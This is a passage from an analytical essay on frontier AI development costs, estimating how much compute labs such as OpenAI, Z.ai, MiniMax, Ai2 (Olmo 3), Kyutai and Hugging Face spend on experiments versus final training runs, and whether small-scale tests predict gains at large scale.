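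Better software can save some of this time. The Miles run was asynchronous, meaning that half of its chips kept generating attempts while the other half trained the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that sending data between chips while they calculate makes work of this kind up to 1.96 times as fast. A follower can copy these techniques, and doing so helps a lab with few chips as much as a lab with many.

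Crashes become more frequent as clusters grow because more parts can fail. Trinity Large was among the first big runs on B300 systems, and the chips had recurring faults that new firmware only gradually reduced. The engineers kept spare machines ready and set an alarm to go off if no training step finished within three minutes.

The model itself can also fail. In the first few runs of Arcee AI's Trinity Large, training looked normal at first, but then the network sent more and more tokens to a few of its experts (the parts that share its work), and others collapsed. Lowering the learning rate and making two other targeted changes helped only for a while. With very little time left, the team made six changes at once, including a balancing method it had only briefly tested at very small scale. The run recovered and Arcee AI got its model on time, but nobody could say which change had fixed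 it, which left the question open for the next model. A lab with more chips could have tested the changes separately, in parallel with the main run.

Before the last phase of pretraining, the team also changed how it mixed documents, because the new method looked too good to save for a later run. The EleutherAI members had described mid-run changes like this.

Evaluation takes less time than training, but labs repeat it after every stage. Testing reasoning models is slow because they write long answers. A lab with more chips can run the tests in parallel, but researchers still have to read the results and choose a version before the next stage can start.

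### When a follower can skip pretraining

When a rival's advance comes from post-training, a follower can reuse a base model, its own or one it downloads. For example, all the releases of Trinity Large come from one pretraining run, and Arcee AI also published a version from 10 trillion tokens into that run.

Outsiders can adapt very large models with relatively few chips. The Miles run trained Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, on coding tasks with 64 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes fine-tuning all of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's parameters on 128 Huawei Ascend chips for 800 steps without a failed update. These tests show that the training works at this scale, but not that a group with so few chips could bring the models up to the level of a frontier lab's.

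Labs can also add some architectural changes to an existing base model. DeepSeek developed a sparse form of attention that picks out the relevant parts of a long text, which roughly halves the compute needed to process it. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.ai added this method to its own base model through continued pretraining. The main stage took 20 billion tokens, compared with the 943.7 billion DeepSeek used for its V3.2 model. The converted model came close to Z.ai's original on long-context tests, and the two tied after the same fine-tuning.

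Other designs did not transfer as well. Z.ai took a smaller model, replaced half of its attention layers with ones that need less compute, and trained each variant on another 190 billion tokens. The simplest variant, which alternated the two kinds of layer, scored 45 on a long-context benchmark, down from 75 for the original model. The best variant still lost almost six points. If a rival's advance depends on a design like this, a follower may have to pretrain a new model to get the full benefit. The same is true if the advance comes from the pretraining data, though continued pretraining can add some of what is missing.

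How much time a follower saves also depends on the age of its base model. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that developers spend a little under a year on each one. He says Chinese companies average eight months between new flagship base models, but he got this number from ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, a Chinese lab's newest base model will be four months old on average when a rival releases something new.

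Scher has also argued that labs should replace their base models every two to six months, because newer ones cost less to serve. In his hypothetical example, a model that is 40 percent cheaper to run saves OpenAI $100 million in one month, which could pay for its training. He has low confidence in this argument, and OpenAI seems to have kept the same base model for much longer. According to Scher, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said in an interview that the company worked from GPT-4o's base model from April 2024 to December 2025. Brockman said this was because a new pretraining run is very hard and needs the whole company to work closely together.

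The savings are also much smaller for a compute-poor lab. Z.ai spent about $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025, so cutting that by 40 percent would have saved less than $4 million. Such a lab has little reason to pretrain again until its old base limits the model's abilities.

### The wait for chips and data centres

All these durations start on the day the cluster is ready. Epoch AI estimates how long a lab has to wait for its compute, depending on how much it invests:

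| Source of compute | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

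Arcee AI fits the first row. It spent $20 million, including salaries and data, on four models over six months. According to The Decoder, that was about half of the venture capital it had raised. Cloud companies often let customers reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips at short notice, enough for a run of about 10^24 FLOP. Larger runs have usually needed chips that the lab owns. Meta, for instance, trained Llama 3 on roughly 20,000 of its own. A lab that has to buy chips after a rival's release and then needs 56 days for the run will finish about eight months after the release, even if it has no research left to do.

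These times are typical, and a determined company can beat them. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but Epoch AI estimates a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion site. As a rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Leaders therefore have to commit to their next clusters long before they know what rivals will release, while a small lab that rents compute can respond almost immediately.

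Epoch AI expected the longer waits to slow compute growth at the biggest labs, but there was little sign of this by late 2026. OpenAI's compute spending had grown about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* now puts its growth at threefold a year and Anthropic's at fourfold. Epoch AI found that the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Spending and computing power are different measures, but the leaders seem to be taking a growing share of new chips. If so, renting compute may not stay quick or cheap for everyone else. Z.ai's compute shortage may be an early sign of this, although export controls probably contributed.

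## How much compute goes to experiments

Labs use most of their R&D compute for experiments and only a small part for the final runs that produce their released models. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Their estimates imply that the ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute was about 9, 7 and 3.4, respectively. This ratio is r in the delay formula, so it limits how much time a follower can save by knowing in advance what works.

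Spending on experiments also explains why the quoted cost of a model is usually far below the cost of developing it. The $5.576 million figure for DeepSeek V3 covers only the training run. If DeepSeek's experiments cost 3.4 times as much as the run, as at MiniMax, the company spent about $25 million on compute to develop the model. At OpenAI's ratio, it would have spent about $58 million. A competitor who learned exactly what works could avoid most of the spending on experiments.

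### Estimates from company accounts

MiniMax and Z.ai disclose their R&D compute spending, but not how much of it goes to final runs. Denain and Wu therefore estimated the cost of each released model's final run and counted the rest of the spending as experiments.

Denain and Wu allowed one quarter between spending and release, so they matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its 2025 releases. They matched Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with its releases from October 2024 to September 2025.

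Epoch AI's database lists the training compute of most of these models in FLOP. Denain and Wu converted it to dollars as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Dividing a model's training compute by a GPU's peak speed times its utilisation gives the number of GPU-hours. For nearly all the models, the estimates use the H800's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, pretraining utilisation of 15 to 35 percent, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, a model that took 10^24 FLOP would need about 1.1 million GPU-hours and cost about $2.2 million. Across the full range of these assumptions, the cost would be between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

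Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different values to reflect this uncertainty. Each simulation used one price and one level of utilisation for all the models, on the grounds that both depend mainly on market conditions at the time. If the assumed price is too low, it is too low for every model, so the errors don't cancel out. Utilisation in reinforcement learning is especially uncertain, and the paper gives a range of 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. Using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of final runs and make the ratio smaller.

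Applying the estimated shares to each company's spending gives these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Company and spending period | R&D compute | Final runs | Experiments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 480 | 4,520 | 9.4 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | 216 | 27 | 189 | 7.1 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 | 32 | 109 | 3.4 |

OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much on final training runs as either of the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. On experiments, it spent about 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. Followers train smaller models, which need smaller experiments, and this offsets some of the gap. But if a method can only be shown to work in a test of a certain size, OpenAI could afford dozens of such tests for each one MiniMax could.

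The difference has probably grown. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If half of the 2025 budget went to R&D, and OpenAI split that R&D spending as it did in 2024, it spent about $7.5 billion on experiments in 2025.

### How firm the estimates are

OpenAI has not published accounts, so Epoch AI based the 2024 estimate on press reports about documents the company showed investors that September, which included projections for the last quarter. The reports put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, total R&D compute was $6 billion and the ratio was about 11.5.

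The estimate of OpenAI's final runs depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. All three values are unlikely to be at the top of their ranges, but if they were, OpenAI's ratio would be at most about 3. The smaller models add further uncertainty. For example, Epoch AI assumed that the o-series reasoning models took between 1 and 30 percent of the base model's compute.

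The totals for the two Chinese companies are also less certain than they look. Denain and Wu's $141 million for MiniMax is supposed to include the last quarter of 2024. But Epoch AI's company breakdown, shown earlier, puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for January to September 2025 alone, which leaves nothing for that quarter. If MiniMax did buy research compute then, its ratio was higher than 3.4.

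For Z.ai, the same breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million for the half-year before. Either the two calculations count different things or Z.ai's spending rose more than fivefold in six months. If spending did grow that fast, Z.ai's ratio depends heavily on the assumed delay between spending and release, and assuming two quarters instead of one would reduce it from 7 to roughly 4. On the other hand, Denain and Wu counted only the fees Z.ai pays to outside suppliers of compute. Including the chips it owns or leases would raise its total and probably its ratio.

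Denain and Wu hoped that more companies would go public and disclose similar figures. Anthropic has now published its prospectus, and Tom's Hardware calculates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool, and its published totals do not separate final runs from experiments. Even if half of this money went to final runs, the other half would be about 16 times what Z.ai spent on experiments in the full year to June 2025. OpenAI has postponed its listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so its figures will remain estimates for now.

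### Whether followers experiment less

Denain and Wu used their three estimates to test whether followers, who can skip some experiments, use a larger share of their compute for final runs. MiniMax's ratio of 3.4 is well below OpenAI's 9.4, as the theory predicts. Anthropic's claim that MiniMax trained on Claude's outputs at a large scale would also fit the theory. Z.ai also trails the leaders, but its ratio of 7 is not clearly different from OpenAI's.

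MiniMax's result depends mostly on Hailuo, its family of video models. MiniMax did not disclose enough to calculate the training compute of Hailuo 02, so Denain and Wu estimated that it cost between $5 million and $51 million. Their central estimate of $18 million is about 40 percent of MiniMax's total training compute for 2025. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of the company's revenue.

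Leaving the Hailuo family out of the final runs reduces the final runs' share of R&D compute from 22.6 to 12.2 percent. The ratio rises to about 7, almost the same as Z.ai's, with a 90 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 15. As Denain and Wu point out, this calculation overstates the ratio because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments. If Hailuo used a third of MiniMax's R&D compute, in line with its share of revenue, the ratio for the remaining models would be about 4.5. MiniMax's language models may therefore have needed somewhat less experimentation than OpenAI's, but the evidence is weak.

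All three ratios compare spending, not operations performed. Chips do less useful work per hour during experiments because they sit idle between runs, jobs fail and researchers stop to fix errors. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, OpenAI's ratio in FLOP would be 4.7. Spending is still the better measure for estimating delays, because a chip reserved for an experiment is unavailable for the final run even when idle.

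Denain and Wu conclude that they cannot tell whether followers experiment less, because they have estimates for only three companies and the error bars are wide. Those estimates more strongly support the finding that final training runs take a minority of R&D compute at companies that differ greatly in size, country and business model.

### The Olmo 3 logs

Project logs avoid much of this guesswork because they record how long each run used the chips. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the GPU-hours for the Olmo 3 family, which has 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, each in a reasoning and an instruction-following version. Experiments, failed runs and other development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82.2 percent, which gives an experiment-to-final ratio of 4.6.

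| Stage | Experiments (GPU-hours) | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Experiments' share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,790,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% | 2.2 |
| Midtraining and data mixing | 2,419,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% | 39 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 278,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% | 13 |
| Preference tuning | 65,000 | 1,900 | 97.1% | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,297,000 | 115,000 | 91.8% | 11 |
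| All stages | 6,850,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% | 4.6 |

The final midtraining runs used very little compute, but the team tried many data mixtures before choosing one. As a result, midtraining and data mixing used almost as much experiment compute as pretraining. A lab catching up could save a lot of time with a reliable data recipe, even though the final stage takes only a day or two.

The reinforcement learning experiments also used a lot of compute, because the reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average and each run needed a huge number of attempts. The chips that updated the model were idle about three-quarters of the time while new attempts were being generated. Researchers also had to repeat these runs to compare reward designs, settings and ways of generating attempts.

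On the 1,024 chips that trained the 32B reasoning model, all the experiments would take about 279 days and the final runs about 60. A follower that already knew what the experiments would show could in principle finish in about 60 days instead of 339. If it could skip only half of the experiments, it would need about 200 days. A follower that already had a suitable base model, and only had to work out the fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, would need about 67 days for experiments and fewer than 6 for final runs.

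These durations are only illustrative. The 60 days cover both model sizes and both versions, while the 56-day timeline of Olmo 3 Think 32B covers a single model and includes evaluation and delays. The team also ran many experiments in parallel and did not keep exactly 1,024 chips busy throughout. Some tests had to wait for earlier results, and total GPU-hours don't include that waiting time.

The total also leaves out about 4.9 million chip-hours for generating synthetic data on Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD chips. Morrison and colleagues list this work separately because an hour on these chips is not equivalent to an hour on an H100. Each AMD unit drew about a third as much power as an H100 doing similar work, so if computing is proportional to power, the synthetic data took the equivalent of roughly 1.6 million H100-hours. Counting it as experiment compute, as Denain and Wu do, would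 raise the ratio from 4.6 to about 5.7.

### Why the Olmo ratio rose

A year earlier, the same group had reported a much lower ratio of development to final training. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, measured the electricity used to build OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters. Development took 459 megawatt-hours and final training 913, a ratio of 0.5. Development was therefore about a third of the total, although the 2026 paper describes it as about 50 percent of total compute.

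The increase is even larger with the correct figure. Measured in electricity, as in the earlier study, Olmo 3's ratio was 4.2, more than eight times the earlier ratio. Part of the difference comes from how the studies classify runs. The earlier study's 913 megawatt-hours for final training include electricity used to train six models that the institute made for internal experiments and never released. Counting those models as experiments would raise the earlier ratio to about 0.66.

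Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the growing number of training stages. A lab that only pretrains has one major cycle of experiments, while the Olmo 3 team had at least six, each with its own data and settings to choose. The added stages explain only part of the increase, because the ratio for Olmo 3's pretraining alone was 2.2, several times the earlier figure. The team was also building a larger model and apparently tested much more before each choice. Morrison and colleagues expect the ratio to keep rising as labs add more stages and start using language models to search for better training recipes automatically.

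They regard Denain and Wu's company estimates as independent support, since Olmo 3's 82 percent falls within the companies' range of 77 to 90 percent. The agreement is encouraging, but the percentages are shares of different kinds of totals. A company's total includes research unrelated to any model it releases that year, while the Olmo 3 total covers the development of one model family.

### Moshi and the cost of novelty

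The ratio can be far higher when a lab attempts something new. Moshi is a speech model with 7 billion parameters that can listen and talk at the same time. Kyutai, a Paris research lab, built it from scratch in nine months and gave outside researchers its training logs. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) traced 3,534 training runs from these logs and also used overall figures for the language model on which Moshi builds.

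The whole project used 372 GPU-years, or about 3 million GPU-hours. Experiments used more than 96 percent of this, and final runs used the rest. Kyutai's supplier had a cluster of 1,016 H100s, which could have supplied the GPU-hours for all the final runs in less than six days.

The parts of the system differed widely. The total compute for the language model was about 6.5 times that of its final run, an experiment-to-final ratio of 5.5. For the main speech model, the total was about 40 times the final runs, a ratio of 39. The logs also give shares for individual training phases:

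| Part of Moshi | Phase | Final run's share of compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | all training | 15.5% | 5.5 |
| Speech tokenizer | all training | 0.9% | 110 |
| Main speech model | pretraining | 3.9% | 25 |
| Main speech model | post-training | 0.9% | 110 |
| Main speech model | fine-tuning | 2.0% | 49 |
| Speech data generator | post-training | 10.6% | 8 |
| Speech data generator | fine-tuning | 8.2% | 11 |

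The tokenizer converts sound into units the model can process, and the data generator produces artificial conversations for fine-tuning. The study counts the compute used to train this generator but leaves out data acquisition and processing.

López-Rauhut and colleagues think novelty explains much of the contrast. Language model developers can draw on years of published experiments, including formulas that use tests on smaller models to predict how a larger one will perform. Speech-to-speech models had no such history, so Kyutai had to do more of its testing at large scale. 19 runs, about one in 200, used 30 percent of the logged compute. Kyutai was also a new lab, so its logs include all of its early exploration, some of which an established lab would have done in previous projects.

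According to the logs, designing the system and tuning its settings took 71 percent of the compute. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14 percent. The lab abandoned 1,472 runs, or 42 percent of the total, but it stopped most of them quickly, so they used only a tenth of the compute.

Another 11 percent went to ablations and safety analyses, mostly after Kyutai had trained the final model. These helped the lab justify its choices in a paper and prepare the release. Such work doesn't necessarily delay training, and excluding it would reduce the overall ratio from at least 24 to about 21, still much higher than the standard language model's.

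### SmolLM3 as a low case

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes far fewer experiments for SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. The main run used 384 GPUs for 30 days, or 276,480 GPU-hours, including occasional downtime. Ablations and debugging took another 161,280 GPU-hours, 0.58 times as much as the main run.

| Work | GPUs | Days | GPU-hours |
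|---|---|---|---|
| Ablations for pretraining | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
| Ablations for midtraining | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 384, then 192 | 3, then 4 | 46,080 |
| Main run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 |

The accompanying text gives 20 days for the pretraining ablations instead of 15, which would raise the ratio to 0.67.

SmolLM3 needed few experiments partly because its design was conventional. The team already had a working recipe from SmolLM2, a smaller English-language model, and used a standard architecture similar to Meta's Llama. It still had to retest the recipe at the new size and add other languages and longer documents. A typical ablation trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight H100s, or about 290 GPU-hours. Because this was a thousandth of the compute for the main run, the team could run over 100 ablations.

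Although the team used a proven recipe, it found a problem after training on 1 trillion tokens and had to start again. The restart and debugging took as many GPU-hours as all the ablations for midtraining. Hugging Face recommends setting aside compute for such problems in addition to planned experiments. It also warns that a lab needs many more ablations if it wants the best possible performance, changes the architecture or has no proven recipe.

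SmolLM3's schedule adds up to 32 days of experiments and debugging and 30 days of main training. Some ablations took place during the main run, so knowing all the results in advance would have saved at most about a month. Better information about a rival's methods can shorten the wait much less for a project like this than for Moshi.

### Why the ratios are not like for like

The ratios range from about 0.5 to over 24 for whole projects, partly because the sources count different things:

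| Case | Measure | Ratio | Treatment of synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | dollars | 9.4 | counted as experiments |
| Z.ai | dollars | 7.1 | counted as experiments |
| MiniMax | dollars | 3.4 | counted as experiments |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 4.6 | listed separately |
| Earlier OLMo models | electricity | 0.5 | not listed |
| Moshi | GPU-hours | over 24 | generator's training counted, data processing left out |
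| SmolLM3 | GPU-hours | 0.58 | not listed |

Hugging Face's figures for SmolLM3 cover pretraining and midtraining but not post-training. Olmo 3's ratio for the same two stages is 3.9, so leaving out post-training explains only a small part of the difference between the two projects. Most of the difference probably comes from how much each team chose to test.

It is also hard to say when a project begins. SmolLM3's ratio excludes the experiments for SmolLM2, although the new model depended on them. A ratio also leaves out experiments by other companies whose ideas a model uses. Hugging Face notes that Qwen's first models started from Llama's architecture and that Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, started from DeepSeek V3's. The developers did not have to repeat all the experiments behind those designs, so a low ratio may mean that another lab had already run some of the necessary experiments.

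Company accounts, by contrast, make the ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute too high, because they include experiments for models that will come out much later, or never. The effect is large in a fast-growing company, where this year's experiments may be for next year's much bigger final run but are compared with this year's smaller ones. OpenAI's compute budget was growing quickly in 2024, so its ratio of 9.4 may overstate how much experimentation went into each of its models.

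The right value of r for the delay formula therefore depends on the project. About 0.6 seems reasonable for a lab that retrains a familiar kind of model with modest changes, and 4 to 6 for a lab that develops a modern language model with all its stages. Moshi suggests that r can exceed 20 if the lab has to invent much of the method. These are rough estimates from a handful of projects, none of them from a frontier lab.

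### What a follower's experiments pay for

A high ratio at a follower doesn't prove that copying takes a lot of compute. If a leader's knowledge spares the follower half of its experiments, the follower can use the freed chips to test its own ideas instead of doing a larger final run. Its ratio then stays the same even though it learned a lot from the leader. Z.ai's ratio of 7 could come from difficult copying, original research or preparation for bigger models, and its accounts don't separate the three.

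Even with a detailed log, some experiments would be hard to classify as copying or original research. When Z.ai compared attention designs for GLM-5, its tests of DeepSeek's method were part of the work of copying. Its tests of the alternatives were closer to original research, but they also helped Z.ai decide whether copying was worthwhile.

A low ratio is just as ambiguous. The follower may have made good use of other labs' work, or it may have had too little money for experiments, as Arcee AI did when it had to fix Trinity Large without testing each change separately.

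Measuring how much compute knowledge saves would require comparing two similar projects, one with the knowledge and one without. Moshi comes close to providing this comparison, because Kyutai built its data generator, a variant of the main speech model, after working out how to train the main model. The ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute fell from about 110 for the main model to 8 for the generator in post-training, and from 49 to 11 in fine-tuning.

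If the search for a recipe normally grows in proportion to the final run, earlier knowledge made about 92 percent of the experiments unnecessary in post-training and 77 percent in fine-tuning. These shares would be values of s in the delay formula. They are probably close to the highest a follower could achieve, because Kyutai had its own code, data, chips and experienced staff. A rival that knew only what Kyutai had published would have had to recreate much of this first. But even with these advantages, Kyutai used 8 to 11 times as much compute on experiments for the generator as on its final runs.

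## Whether small experiments can replace large ones

A lab with few chips can still run many experiments if small ones reliably predict the results of large runs. SmolLM3's developers ran over 100 ablations, each with about a thousandth of the compute of their main run. If tests of that size are reliable, a lab that uses 3.4 times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, as MiniMax did, can run 3,400 of them for each final run. If a test has to be a tenth as large as the final run to be useful, the lab can run only 34.

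Small tests seem good enough for most changes to a training recipe, and companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai have enough compute to run many medium-sized ones. But a few methods whose benefits grow with scale may account for most past gains in training efficiency, and small tests can miss these methods or understate their benefits.

### How a small test predicts a large run

Researchers track a language model's training by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. As training compute C grows, the loss falls in a fairly regular way:

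loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

The floor is the error that remains however much compute the lab uses, and a and b depend on the recipe. Researchers train several small models, estimate a and b, and extend the curve to the size they want. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute (Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*).

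OpenAI was predicting how one recipe would scale, but a lab trying to catch up has to choose between recipes. To compare them, it needs to know the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. If the old and new methods have the same scaling exponent b, this gain is the same at every scale, and a small test measures it correctly. If the new method has a larger b, the gain grows with compute, so a small test understates it.

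A small test can lead a lab to pick the wrong method. A new method might have a gain of 0.5 at 10^19 FLOP, meaning it needs twice as much compute to match the old one. If the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, the method breaks even at 10^20 FLOP and is 16 times as efficient as the old one at 10^24, roughly the size of Trinity Large's pretraining. A lab that tested it only at 10^19 would reject it. If the lab also tested it at 10^17 and 10^18, it would see the gain rise from 0.125 to 0.25 to 0.5 and could infer that the method might overtake the old one at larger scales.

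In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Even the formulas used to extrapolate from small experiments can be wrong. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. The rule recommended too little text for large models, partly because the researchers had tested only small ones. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected it in 2022. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the correction helped the large models of 2023 as much as a 3.7-fold increase in compute would have.

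### The XLab study

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts well-known innovations by whether their benefit depends on compute. An innovation is compute-independent if it helps about as much at low compute as at high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but does little, or even harm, at low compute. The researchers classified the innovations mainly from published papers, then tested five of them on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

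Each test lasted 50,000 training steps. The team counted how many steps the modified model needed to reach the final loss of an unmodified one. The table shows the resulting gains beside published estimates. A value below 1 means that the method increased the compute needed.

| Innovation | Class | Gain in published work | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
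| Mixture-of-experts | dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position embeddings | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Previous three combined | independent | not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

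A useful method can look worthless at first, as multi-query attention did. It saves memory by letting parts of the attention mechanism share stored values, but when it appeared in 2019, researchers tried it mainly on models too small to run short of memory. It became important as models grew, because it lets a trained model generate text much faster. FlashAttention also has a gain of about 1, meaning almost no improvement, when only arithmetic is counted. It does the same arithmetic but moves less data, which made training 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

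The tests support the classification only weakly. The two compute-dependent methods went from harmful to nearly neutral, which fits the theory, but they never showed a clear benefit. The published losses also conflict with the reported gains. In the larger model, both methods finished with a lower loss than the unmodified one, which by the study's definition means a gain of at least 1. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, small tests would greatly overstate the benefit of these methods, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

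In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 percent of the total historical gain. He concludes that labs with more compute have a research advantage, because they can test methods that look unpromising at small scale. Tom Davidson had argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, since progress hadn't slowed even though the world had enough compute for fewer experiments at the size of the largest runs. Josephson replies that leading labs' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal the effects of scale and is far more than most independent researchers have.

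Companies with less compute can still afford many small experiments. Running one for a week on 256 chips costs about $86,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. MiniMax's estimated experiment budget of $109 million would pay for more than 1,200 of these in a year, although some of that money went to video models. OpenAI could have run over 50,000 in 2024. A company like MiniMax can therefore test the ideas it thinks most likely to work, but it can't try nearly as many unlikely ones as OpenAI can.

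### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time in a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they implied that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. A lab that tests changes one by one can therefore overestimate their combined gain, even when every test is accurate.

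They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, none with more than 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to an early transformer. With the Chinchilla correction and the smaller changes, the total gain was about 3,360-fold. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain since 2012 might be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

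Gundlach and colleagues conclude that larger developers gain more from new algorithms. The gain they measure for the transformer grows with compute because the LSTM it is compared with falls further behind. Leaders and followers both already use transformers, so this growth doesn't add to the disadvantage a follower has from having less compute. In the paper's own example of how much the comparison matters, successive mixture-of-experts models appear to gain 63 percent a year on LSTMs but nothing on ordinary transformers, over which their advantage stays at about twofold. A new method puts a follower at an extra disadvantage only if it beats current methods by more at the leader's scale than at the follower's.

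The estimate also depends on the kind of extrapolation that the study warns about. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM tests used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures require extending the curves more than 100,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total gain when the gap between the two curves' exponents was made 25 percent larger or smaller. But a curve that bends outside the tested range would be a bigger problem, and only larger experiments could rule that out.

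### What past innovations cost to develop

A method that helps mainly at large scale may still take little compute to discover. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, both leading open models at release. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper and recorded how powerful the hardware was.

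The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. At the 25 percent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour used earlier, they would now cost about $90. The Chinchilla experiments would cost about $240,000. The most expensive of the 36 innovations, a method that trains models to predict several tokens at once, would cost about $870,000. The experiments for all 36 used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, not much more than Trinity Large's pretraining, and would cost a little over $3 million.

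Nine of the innovations used negligible compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and needed no full training run. Several of these still required a large cluster for a short time. For example, one method for spreading training across many chips was tested on hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

Barnett also asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have blocked about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. Josephson, by contrast, expects controls to slow the discovery of large compute-dependent improvements.

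Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount used has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The stock of AI chips has grown faster, at 3.3-fold a year, so a typical innovation should take a shrinking share of a follower's compute if that compute keeps pace with the stock. Barnett projects that the median innovation will use 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which would cost about $2.2 million at the prices above.

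These figures are lower bounds on the compute that researchers used, because they leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the innovations built on, and most of the later tests that confirmed them at scale. They also exclude closed labs and post-training. MiniMax's yearly experiment budget is over 30 times the estimate for all 36 innovations combined, which suggests that papers report only a small part of what it takes to develop a model. But the innovations might have needed less compute than these figures show, since researchers with fewer chips could have run smaller tests or stopped unpromising ones sooner.

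### Where small tests have worked

Olmo 3's recipe was developed on models with at most 7 billion parameters and worked at 32 billion with only a few settings left to find. This is good evidence that a lab can do most of its research on models smaller than the final one. But the final model had less than five times as many parameters as the 7 billion model, so its success is little evidence about tests a thousand times smaller than the final run. SmolLM3's developers relied on such tests and still had to restart training after a trillion tokens.

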